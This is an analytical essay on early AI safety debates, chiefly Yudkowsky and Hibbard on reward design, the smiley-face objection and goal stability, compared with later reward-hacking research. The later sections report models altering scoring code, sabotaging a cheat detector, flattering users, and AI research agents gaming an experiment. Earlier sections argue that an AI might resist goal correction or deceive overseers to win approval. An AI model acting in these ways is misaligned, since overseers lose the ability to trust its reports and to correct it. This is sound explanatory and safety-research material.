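Secrecy is harder to maintain when more groups have to agree to it. The 1939 agreement failed because of one laboratory, though only two groups were doing the crucial experiment. If ten laboratories each independently have a 90% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all ten keep it is 35%. With fifty laboratories, it is 0.5%. AI researchers publish their ideas widely and can copy software at almost no cost, so general secrecy would be much harder to keep than it was for uranium. But training the largest AI models now takes data centres that few organisations can afford, which few people expected in 2005. This makes agreements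 among the leading developers more realistic than they would be if an ordinary computer were enough.

The hazard was easier to identify in nuclear physics and genetic engineering than in AI. Szilard's colleagues could measure the number of neutrons per fission, and Berg's could name the virus, the bacterium and the next experiment. People who wrote about superintelligence in 2005 had no comparable measurement and could not name the dangerous experiment. They were more like Szilard in 1934, when he understood that a growing chain reaction would be powerful but did not know what might cause one. Similarly, Good described an intelligence explosion but could not say how much each machine would improve the next. Nobody knew whether the missing discovery would come in five years, as it did for Szilard, or not at all.

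**Commercial stakes.** The 1974 moratorium stopped a small set of academic experiments for about seven months. Martin Rees, a British astronomer who has written about such risks, doubts that scientists could reach a voluntary consensus as easily today, because competition and commercial pressure are greater. AI researchers tried in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute brought leading figures in the field to Asilomar for a meeting that produced a list of principles. CSER (2017), a research centre at Cambridge, described the meeting as a sequel to a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. In March 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but no leading company stopped in response. The pause would have delayed the companies' main products, not just a few experiments. The NIH could also withhold money from biologists who ignored its rules, but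 the institute had no such power over the companies.

An atomic bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so governments could try to control bombs by controlling uranium and constraining each other. Bacteria can multiply and evolve on their own, which is why Asilomar relied on containment. Unlike bacteria, a very capable AI system might work out what a safety rule is for and look for a way around it, so a barrier that stops random escapes may not stop it. Rules that match containment to risk also assume that scientists can estimate an experiment's risk beforehand. But AI developers often learn what a system can do only after they have built it, so they would have to choose the containment level before knowing what they need to contain.

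## What safety research was possible before the machines existed?

Researchers in 2005 had no very capable AI to test, but they could still study which goals such a machine should have, how its builders might give it those goals, and how the attempt might fail. Kurzweil doubted that a purely technical strategy could work, while Yudkowsky and Hibbard thought the technical design mattered a great deal. Yudkowsky and Hibbard each published a design, and they disagreed about whether Hibbard's would destroy the world.

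Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky wanted to control a machine with a list of rules. The best-known rules were the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction in 1942, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) objected that laws are always ambiguous, which is why societies need judges, and that a superintelligent machine might search its laws for loopholes as a lawyer would. Yudkowsky thought this fear came mostly from imagining the machine as a person. His own objection to outside restraints was that designers could not count on holding a much more intelligent machine by force.

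### Goals that survive self-improvement

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted Friendly AI to stay beneficial however far it improved beyond the first systems able to plan in the real world. This requirement rules out the many safeguards that work only because the AI is not very clever or believes something false. Such safeguards will fail once the AI has improved enough.

Self-improvement is also a reason to settle an AI's goals first. An AI that can rewrite its own program will judge each change by the goals it already has. Suppose its only goal is to prove theorems, and its programmers later want it to also care about people. A version that sometimes stops work to avoid harming people would prove fewer theorems, so the AI has a reason to reject the change. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion mathematically in 2009. An early mistake in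 the goals could therefore last, and the machine might resist attempts to fix it.

This argument applies to a machine that plans with explicit goals. A system without clear goals might drift instead, and Yudkowsky considered that equally dangerous.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should treat its programmers' words as evidence about the goals they were trying to describe, rather than as the final definition of those goals. He called this "external reference semantics". If a programmer makes a typing error, the AI should then conclude that somebody made a mistake, not that its goals have changed.

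He also separated goals from beliefs about facts. He imagined a country where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI that shares this goal could direct traffic without joining either party, because it could find out which side causes fewer accidents.

By 2006 Yudkowsky could not think of any particular positive proposal in the design that he would still call correct, apart from a standard piece of probability theory, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other methods. But the idea that a machine should be unsure of its own goals returned in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Russell's approach, the machine starts out uncertain about what people prefer and learns it from their behaviour.

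A calculation with invented numbers shows why uncertainty might make a machine safer. Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first, and the owner knows the answer, it acts only in the good case and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine should therefore ask unless asking reduces the value by more than 4. A machine that is certain of its goals expects to gain nothing by asking, even when it is wrong about them.

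### What people would want if they knew more

Even a machine that reliably pursues its goals needs good ones. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so anyone who hands him box A has done what he said but has not helped him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred really wants, as opposed to what he asks for.

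He suggested that the first very capable AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole. It would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would account for how people affect each other as they learn and argue, and would act only where the resulting wishes agree.

Yudkowsky described three ways this prediction could go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when someone might come to want any of several things. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when a person would reject a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is today.

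Yudkowsky wanted agreement to depend on how strong and clear people's preferences were, as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gave no formula, but if strength simply multiplied numbers, the 10% would win once they felt more than six times as strongly. He also wanted it to be easier to stop something than to start it. People's distant, wiser selves might want something that nobody alive can understand, and he thought this should count much more as a warning against an action than as an instruction to take one. If the prediction of what people would want became too chaotic, the AI was to call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

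These precautions are sensible, but the proposal lacked a method. Yudkowsky called the central calculation "something complicated" and did not specify it. Human wishes might also fail to converge, no matter how much people learned. It is also unclear how anyone could check the result. People can recognise a correct answer about Fred and the boxes, but if the program produced a wise wish they didn't understand, they could not distinguish it from a program error.

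Yudkowsky thought it was harder to make an AI pursue the intended goal at all, without wiping out the human species, than to choose the ideal goal. He warned that arguing about the ideal goal was easy, fun and distracting. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered that proposal obsolete almost immediately.

### A machine rewarded for human happiness

Hibbard's designs used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn a reward. He thought builders should protect people by choosing what the machine is rewarded for.

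In his 2001 design, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the finished recogniser permanently into a much more intelligent machine, which would earn reward when people were happy and lose it when they were not.

By 2004 Hibbard had decided that a permanent recogniser was a mistake, because people and their world would keep changing. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* replaced it with a two-layer design in which both layers keep learning. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the people it currently recognises as human. The second learns how to act in the world, and its reward is human happiness as the first layer measures it. Hibbard wanted the machine to have no other reward for its actions in the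 world, so its own survival would have no value in itself.

He also tried to anticipate ways in which such a machine might misbehave:

- It might give people brief pleasures that make them miserable later. Hibbard therefore gave much more weight to the long term, and by 2005 he had changed the goal from happiness to long-term life satisfaction.
- It might neglect a miserable minority. He wanted the machine to concentrate on the least happy, as a mother does with the child who needs her most.
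- It might kill unhappy people to raise the average. He proposed that the machine should go on counting people after death, at the lowest possible level of happiness.

The last rule works if the machine maximises an average. Suppose three people have happiness levels of 9, 7 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, an average of 6. If the third dies and drops out of the calculation, the average rises to 8. If he still counts, with a score of 0, the average falls to 5.3, so the machine can't raise it by killing him.

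The rule works badly with the version in Hibbard's 2005 essay, where the machine should "maximize the happiness of the least happy people". Once anyone has died, the lowest level is 0 and stays there whatever the machine does, so the instruction gives no guidance. Hibbard noticed a similar difficulty with living people who can't be consoled, and hoped that a superintelligent machine would leave nobody in that state.

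His 2004 version avoids this problem because it only gives unhappiness more weight. A later version also avoids it, by applying a function that rises more and more slowly to each person's satisfaction, measured from 0 to 1. With a square root, for example, raising someone from 0.04 to 0.09 adds 0.10 to the total, while raising someone from 0.81 to 0.86 adds less than 0.03. The machine then helps the worst off first without ignoring everyone else.

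### Would it fill the world with smiling dolls?

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay already mentioned an AI that learns to make humans smile and ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Critics made the same objection to Hibbard online. If the machine earns reward for each smile, and its recogniser accepts a doll's smile, then it can earn reward far more easily from dolls than from people.

Hibbard answered in July 2005 that this assumes humans can recognise people and their happiness better than a superintelligent machine can. He called that assumption absurd and added that the machine would constantly relearn what counts as a happy person.

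In his 2006 draft chapter, Yudkowsky quoted the 2001 design as an example of technical failure. He illustrated the problem with a story, which may not be true, about a neural network that the US Army trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did well at first but failed on new photographs, because all the training photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise clouds.

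Hibbard (2006) objected in an e-mail on 5 June that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He wrote that any superintelligence would recognise people better than people do, and that tiny pictures would not fool it. He also asked Yudkowsky to criticise the 2004 design instead of the one Hibbard had abandoned. In his public *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called it contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

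The next day Yudkowsky (2006) replied that calling the mistake stupid meant judging the machine by its programmers' wishes. He argued that a machine does not check its program against what the programmers meant and reject it if the two differ, because "The AI *is* the code." If the code rewards the wrong thing, a more intelligent machine will only be better at getting it.

He also explained why tests might miss the problem. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves well. It cannot yet make billions of tiny faces, and nobody teaches it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, it is too powerful to correct, and the vast number of false smiles outweighs its programmers' frowns.

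On 12 June he said that telling two things apart is different from sorting them as people would. Any program can tell a smiling person from a smiley face, since the two images contain different data, but it still has to decide whether both belong in the category "smile". He imagined an AI that has learned from 15 examples, three of them smiles and the rest dogs, cats, boats and a car. It is then given 18 new things to sort, including real smiles, smiley faces and galaxies. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort those 18 into smiles and non-smiles, and all of them fit the 15 examples, so which one the AI chooses depends on how it generalises.

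Yudkowsky thought the two-layer design had the same flaw one level down. If the machine's idea of happiness depends on signs of human agreement, it could make tiny speakers that play "Yes! Good job!"

Hibbard (2006) replied three days later that people agree well enough about categories to understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with humans would learn to sort things as they do, and almost everyone agrees that a smiley face is not a person. He did not think anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so he thought a design that made friendliness more likely was about the best people could do.

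Yudkowsky's objection is very strong against the 2001 design. Hibbard called the combination of a brilliant planner and a poor recogniser contradictory, but he planned to train the recogniser on "relatively simple machines" and then keep it fixed, so the planner would go on improving after the recogniser had stopped.

The objection is weaker against the 2004 design, in which people can correct the recogniser as strange new cases appear. Hibbard was also right that a capable machine can learn how people use words like "smile" and "human". But learning what people mean does not make a machine act on it. A student who copies his answers in a French exam knows that the examiners want to test his French. The two-layer machine likewise gets its reward from signs of agreement, which a powerful machine could produce by deceiving, pressuring or changing people.

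### The error Hibbard admitted

Hibbard eventually found a different fault in his own idea. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) wrote that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. This could happen even with a perfect recogniser, because people would really be satisfied once the machine had lowered their expectations or altered their brains. After that, he considered the argument about smiley faces moot.

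He described this as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, which the AI theorist Marcus Hutter had discussed in a 2005 book. So the relevant theory was available when Hibbard wrote his essay on machine ethics. In 2011, the theorists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau used mathematics, with no need for an advanced machine, to argue that such agents would also choose to tamper with their own observations if that brought more reward.

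Simple experiments could reveal similar faults. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Researchers in 2005 could have built many more such small examples and tested remedies, which would have been more useful than another exchange about superintelligent machines and dolls.

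In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard proposed a remedy that uses two agents in sequence. The first agent builds a model of the world, including each person's values, but takes no actions. It learns from conversations that separate AIs of about human ability hold with people. The second agent then acts. To judge a possible future, it has its model of each person, as that person was at the start, explore the future and rate it from 0 to 1.

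Suppose a person rates a life of drugged contentment at 0.3 today but would rate it at 0.9 after the machine had altered her. She would rate a real improvement in her life at 0.6 both today and after the alteration. A machine that maximises her later ratings chooses the drugs, while Hibbard's new machine chooses the real improvement because it uses her present ratings.

A drawback of this remedy is that people sometimes change their values for good reasons. A machine that judged everything by the values of 1800 would have defended slavery in many countries. Hibbard wanted the second agent to relearn people's values from time to time, which would allow for moral progress but also give the machine a slower way to influence the values later used to judge it. In his 2019 essay *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, he acknowledged that nobody could practically run the full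 calculation. He also noted that the 2012 paper had won a safety prize from Yudkowsky's own Singularity Institute.

### Machine ethics for limited systems

More conventional research on AI and ethics also existed in 2005. That autumn the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on machine ethics, and Hibbard submitted a version of his essay to it. By his later account, the papers dealt almost entirely with AI that reasons by logic rather than AI that learns. One exception used a neural network to classify moral decisions.

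The organisers, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, presented two small programs in *Towards Machine Ethics* (2005). They named the first Jeremy, after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A user told it how strongly each action would please or displease each person, for how long and with what probability. Jeremy multiplied the three numbers for each person, added the results and recommended the action with the highest total. An action with an 80% chance of giving two people a pleasure of strength 1 for three days would score 0.8 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 4.8. The second program weighed duties such as keeping promises and avoiding harm against each other, and adjusted their weights when a trainer disagreed with its answer.

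These programs avoided the hardest parts of the problem that Yudkowsky and Hibbard were studying. The user supplied all the facts and predictions, the program gave advice, and a person decided whether to follow it. Jeremy could not raise its score by changing anybody's mind. But its programmers could run it, find a case where it gave bad advice and improve the program, which nobody could do with Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

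Little of this work carried over directly, because engineers did not build language models out of logical rules. But developers still have to decide which principles a machine should follow. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written "constitution", and OpenAI publishes a long specification of how its models should behave. Both documents must handle conflicts between duties, as the second program did.

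### Learning a reward from human judgements

The method that made language models into usable assistants resembles Hibbard's two-layer design. This comparison is in hindsight and does not imply that his work influenced the later method.

Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which clip was better. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gave each clip a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B was

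*P*(A over B) = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

If the reward model scores clip A one point higher than clip B, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is about 73%. The program then learned to earn high scores from the reward model while people kept judging new clips. With about 900 judgements, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, even though nobody had written a reward for backflips.

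| | Hibbard's design of 2004 | Learning from human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| What the first layer learns | Who is human and how happy they are | Which of two results people prefer |
| Who corrects it | Everyone it recognises as human | Usually paid reviewers, sometimes users |
| When it learns | All the time | In rounds during training |
| What the second layer does | Acts to increase human happiness | Acts to earn a high score |
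| Period that counts | A whole life | Usually one answer or one task |

The experiments support Hibbard's change of mind about permanent recognisers. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the judgements in advance, training often went wrong. In the video game Pong, some programs learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played endless rallies. Fresh judgements could correct this because they covered the new behaviour.

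Further judgements help only if people can see what is happening. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand from the same project that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The reviewers approved, which made this a small working example of Yudkowsky's objection to the first layer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a program pursues a learned reward too hard. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they selected more strongly for the smaller model's approval, its scores kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell. For one method, the large model's score followed

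*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the program has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and is back to zero when *d* is 10.

Larger reward models trained on more data held up better. This is partial evidence against Yudkowsky's earlier claim that more computing power "helps not at all" with Friendly AI. Larger models are much better at learning what people mean, but the learned reward still differs from the intended one.

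### Models that game their rewards

By 2025 researchers could test whether a machine that understood an intention would also follow it. METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that some of the newest models cheated on programming and research tasks, for instance by altering the code that measured their results. OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts on one set of research tasks, but in less than 1% on a larger and more varied set. When METR asked o3, after it had cheated, whether its conduct matched what the user wanted, it said no.

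This is very close to the situation Yudkowsky described in 2006. The model could classify cheating correctly, as Hibbard expected, but it cheated anyway, probably because training had rewarded results that passed the test. The low rate on the larger set shows that such behaviour depends heavily on the task. On the research tasks, the models could often see the scoring code.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming exercises where cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the program in 12% of cases.

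The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it worked on its own. Yudkowsky had warned that good behaviour in one setting might not carry over to another, though he expected the change to come when the AI gained great power, whereas here it came with a different kind of task. The researchers also found a simple remedy that neither he nor Hibbard had suggested. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared.

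Hibbard's worry about immediate pleasure also proved justified. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, and that this had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer at that moment. Hibbard wanted to reward satisfaction over a whole life, but developers can't wait decades to measure that before training the next model, so they still have to use short-term signs or predictions.

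### AI systems that do safety research

Now that capable models exist, they can also do some of the research. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025), Anthropic described AI agents that search other models for hidden faults. Researchers had trained one model to have such a fault. A single agent identified it in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers knew the right answer in advance, which they would not know for a new model.

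Anthropic went further in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). It had nine copies of its model Claude work on how a weak teacher can train a stronger student without holding it back, a problem that matters for supervising superintelligence. The experiment used two small language models as teacher and student. The score was the percentage by which a method closed the performance gap between a student trained on the weak teacher's answers and one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days. The copies of Claude closed 97% after five more days and about 800 hours of combined work.

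The result is impressive but narrow. The researchers chose a problem with a single score that a computer could calculate, and most questions about goals have no such score. The best method worked less well on programming tasks and brought no clear improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its own full-sized models. When Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on open-ended research, the original authors rejected both results, which suggests that the agents would do worse on problems without a score.

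Some of the agents also gamed the experiment. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the student evaluate programs, but it ran them itself to see which ones worked. The researchers understood the problem well enough to see that the high scores had not come from better teaching, so they were able to disqualify these entries.

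## Should dangerous technologies be given up or defended against?

Even if someone found a reliable way to give machines safe goals, somebody else could still build a dangerous machine. Joy thought people should give up the most dangerous technologies, a policy he called relinquishment. Kurzweil wanted to keep developing them and spend far more on defences. Vinge doubted that bans work, and hoped people could raise their intelligence enough to keep up with events.

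### Joy's case for giving up some knowledge

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but an inventor he respected was now telling him that they might come soon. He argued in *Wired* that GNR differed from the weapons of the twentieth century in two ways. First, an engineered germ or a self-copying robot can multiply, unlike a bomb, which explodes once. Second, he expected people to need only knowledge to misuse GNR, not the rare materials and closely guarded information that a nuclear weapon takes. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared that it would put enormous power in the hands of individuals.

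A catastrophe can become likely when many individuals have the means to cause one, even if each is very unlikely to do so. In a hypothetical case where ten governments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, the chance rises to 63%. The total risk is higher because there are 100,000 times as many people as governments, while each person is only a thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe.

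Joy considered defences and rejected them. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous, had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators as an immune system destroys germs. Joy thought nothing could prevent such a shield from attacking the living world by mistake. He also claimed that the side effects of building any shield against GNR would be at least as dangerous as the technologies. This claim is much too broad, since it would also apply to a stockpile of vaccines.

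Joy's main evidence that relinquishment can work was that the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The government had realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy for others to copy, so its own research would help its enemies. An international convention against biological weapons followed in 1972. Joy did not mention that the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. The American decision may still have been right, because the reason for it applied whether or not the Soviet Union complied.

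He admitted that GNR would be harder to police, since companies develop it for ordinary products and inspectors cannot easily tell a forbidden project from a legitimate one. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, an ethical code for scientists like the Hippocratic oath, and whistleblowers willing to risk their careers. He accepted that people would lose some privacy.

Joy's essay also shows how a forecast can lead someone to give up the wrong thing. Physicists had once convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 another physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical, and Joy began to expect "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, within about 20 years. Nobody has built one, and a ban based on his forecast would have stopped useful research on small devices while probably preventing no harm.

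### Would a ban weaken the defenders?

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about much of the danger. In his July 2005 lecture, he complained that event organisers paired them as optimist and pessimist, and said he always ended up defending Joy's view that the dangers were technically possible. Both thought technology should progress, but they disagreed about how much of it people could give up.

In "The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR", a chapter of his 2005 book, Kurzweil argued that engineers in electronics, medicine and many other fields will arrive at nanotechnology if they keep making things smaller, through hundreds of steps that are each harmless. A government therefore couldn't stop it by closing a single project. He thought that stopping all this work would take a worldwide totalitarian state, and that some of it would carry on underground. Responsible scientists would then lose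 the tools they need to build defences, while people working illegally would still have them.

Kurzweil also thought stopping would be wrong. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that people had a moral imperative to continue because so much suffering remained. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes a magazine interview from that year in which he called the defensive work "a race" and said there was "no alternative."

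Whether a ban helps depends on how much it hinders attackers and how much it hinders defenders. Suppose a million people would together make one attempt a year. If a ban stops a share *b* of the attempts and defences stop a share *d* of the rest, the expected number of successful attacks is (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*) a year.

| Attempts the ban stops | Remaining attempts the defences stop | Chance of a successful attack in a year |
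|---|---|---|
| None | None | 63% |
| 99% | None | 1% |
| None | 99% | 1% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% |

The last row describes what Kurzweil feared. The ban stops only half of attempts, and it slows defensive research so much that each remaining attempt is ten times as likely to succeed. People then suffer five times as much harm as they would with good defences and no ban. But a ban that stops 99% of attempts cannot make things worse in this example, even if it leaves no defences. Kurzweil's argument therefore depends on both of his claims, that many people would evade a broad ban and that it would severely weaken defensive research. He gave reasons for both claims but did not estimate the size of either effect.

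He did accept narrow limits, which he called fine-grained relinquishment. He supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that engineers should not build machines able to replicate in the natural environment. He also accepted that short, targeted moratoriums like the one before Asilomar might sometimes be necessary. Joy asked for limits on "certain kinds of knowledge", so the two men's positions were closer than the words "ban" and "progress" suggest.

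The privacy objection to Joy's inspections applies at least as strongly to Kurzweil's alternative. He wanted police and intelligence agencies to use the most powerful surveillance technology available. Once people had software running in their bodies and brains, he thought, governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it. He acknowledged the potential for abuse and hoped for a middle way.

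### The precedent of computer viruses

Kurzweil's best evidence that defenders can win was the history of computer viruses. He told his audience in July 2005 that nobody had taken the internet down for even a few seconds, although viruses had become more sophisticated and alarmists had expected them to ruin computer networks. Programmers responded to each new threat within hours or days. Viruses did billions of dollars of damage, but he put the benefits of the network at hundreds of times as much. He gave much of the credit to the absence of regulation. Programmers need no licence and anti-virus updates need no official approval, so defenders can move as fast as attackers.

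He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He argued that most people who write viruses would not release a deadly one, and that society would respond far more seriously to such a virus. This is a fair point about pranksters, but Joy was worried about people who want to kill.

Software is also much easier to repair than a body. A user can wipe an infected computer and restore the files from a backup, and a company can send a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. A drug has to be manufactured, tested for safety and given to each patient.

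A worse problem is that programmers learned by trial and error, after each new virus had already done some damage. Kurzweil wrote that people cannot rely on trial and error against threats to human existence, so the success he cites came from a method that he ruled out for the worst cases.

Even in software, a response within hours could be far too late. In January 2003 a program called Slammer doubled the number of computers it had infected about every 8.5 seconds, and infected most of the computers vulnerable to it within ten minutes. It did limited harm largely because its author had not programmed it to destroy anything.

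### A Manhattan Project against viruses

Kurzweil put defence against biological threats first because the danger already existed. He thought an ordinary college laboratory had the tools to make an engineered virus. Natural viruses are seldom deadly, easily spread and slow to cause symptoms all at once, but a designer could aim for all three. The long incubation period would let the virus travel widely before anyone noticed. He called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and told Congress that defence against the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics deserved tens of billions of dollars a year. He also wanted laboratories to test random, anonymous blood samples from around the world for unknown germs.

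The plan centred on a rapid response based on RNA interference. A cell makes a protein by copying a gene into messenger RNA, which carries the instructions to the machinery that builds the protein. A short piece of RNA with a matching sequence can attach to the messenger RNA and block it. Viruses need working genes to reproduce, so a drug made of the right RNA should stop them. Scientists would obtain a new virus, read its genome in a few days, design the matching RNA and rush the drug into production. Kurzweil thought that this was possible with the technology of 2005 but that nobody was organising it.

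He expected testing to be the slowest step. Researchers cannot ethically infect volunteers with a deadly virus to see whether a drug works, and US approval usually took five to ten years. He was then on a US Army science advisory group, and reported that the Army, which was responsible for responding to biological attacks, was very worried about this.

The COVID-19 pandemic tested the general idea with a different technology. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed a vaccine within days. The vaccine used messenger RNA to train the immune system, whereas Kurzweil had proposed switching off the virus's genes. Regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, so trials and manufacturing accounted for almost all of the delay. Kurzweil was right that design would be quick and testing slow. But trials were needed for more than regulatory approval, because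 many promising treatments turned out not to work. Eleven months is also far too long against the virus he feared, because if cases double every five days, they grow 64-fold in a month.

He also predicted that antiviral nanorobots would end the danger of engineered viruses in the 2020s. Such nanorobots do not exist, so the danger he expected to be short-lived remains.

### The genome of the 1918 influenza virus

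In October 2005 two teams of American scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. The US government put the full genome in GenBank, a public database. On 9 October Kurzweil called for its immediate removal, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005). Eight days later he and Joy made their case in the *New York Times*.

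Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, thought the genome more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, partly because using it requires no rare material like plutonium or enriched uranium. Making the virus from scratch would be difficult, they wrote, but inserting its eight genes into an ordinary flu virus might be easier. They also thought a virus could kill more people, putting the possible deaths at up to a million for a bomb in a modern city and tens of millions or more for a deadly, contagious virus. They called publishing the genome "extremely foolish", in words that Boing Boing (2005) reprinted.

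Scientists who favoured publication said the genome would help others detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy replied that researchers could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that helped make the virus so deadly, and share the full sequence only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. They asked for international agreements among scientific organisations and for the Manhattan-style project that Kurzweil had already proposed. They admitted it was probably too late to withdraw this genome.

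The comparison with 1918 somewhat overstates the risk. Later human flu viruses descended from the 1918 virus, so many people in 2005 would have had some immunity, and doctors had antibiotics for the bacterial infections that had killed many of the victims in 1918. But their general point does not depend on this virus, since the same policy would apply to the sequence of a virus to which nobody was immune.

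Kurzweil's position on secrecy is hard to reconcile with his argument that defenders had succeeded against computer viruses because knowledge was widely available, and that restricting it would have made the situation far less stable. His rapid-response system also needs genome sequences, because nobody can design a matching RNA without one. Restricted sharing is a reasonable compromise, since most defenders would still get the data. But somebody has to decide who qualifies, and the first laboratory to encounter a new outbreak may not be on the approved list.

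The sequence stayed public, and no one is known to have used it in an attack. That is weak evidence that publishing it was safe. If publication had created a 1% chance of an attack each year, there would still have been an 81% chance of no attack in 21 years.

### Ninety minutes to destroy the living world

For nanotechnology, Kurzweil relied on two lines of defence. One was the "broadcast architecture", which the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle proposed. Unlike a living cell, which contains its own complete genetic instructions, a tiny robot could get its instructions from a secure central computer each time it copied itself. The operators could stop it from copying itself by refusing to send them.

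This protects well against accidents, but Kurzweil doubted that it would stop a determined enemy, who could alter the robots to store their instructions and pass them on. Designers could make the memory too small to hold all the instructions, but the enemy could enlarge it. Designers could also encrypt the instructions and give them an expiry date, but people had easily broken similar protections on music files.

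So Kurzweil also wanted an artificial immune system, made of robots that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators. It would have to work very quickly. In his worst case, hostile robots first spread around the world in secret, until they use one in every 10¹⁵ carbon atoms in living things. Then they all start to multiply at once. Consuming the rest would require about 50 doublings, which he estimated would take 90 minutes, or 1.8 minutes each. The robots would consume only about 2% of the living world in the first 80 minutes and the rest in the last 10.

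Robert Freitas, who designed medical nanorobots on paper, thought the defenders should not be able to replicate. Factories built in advance would make them when needed. Kurzweil thought this would work only for a while. If a fixed force of defenders makes up one part in a billion of the living world and the attackers start a million times rarer, the attackers catch up after 20 doublings, or 36 minutes. From then on the defenders are outnumbered, unless they can multiply too.

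But the attack also requires robots that have spread everywhere and can multiply. Kurzweil acknowledged this in one of his book's imaginary conversations, where Charles Darwin points out that a hacker could turn the defenders into attackers by changing their software. Kurzweil's character can only reply that people will have to be careful.

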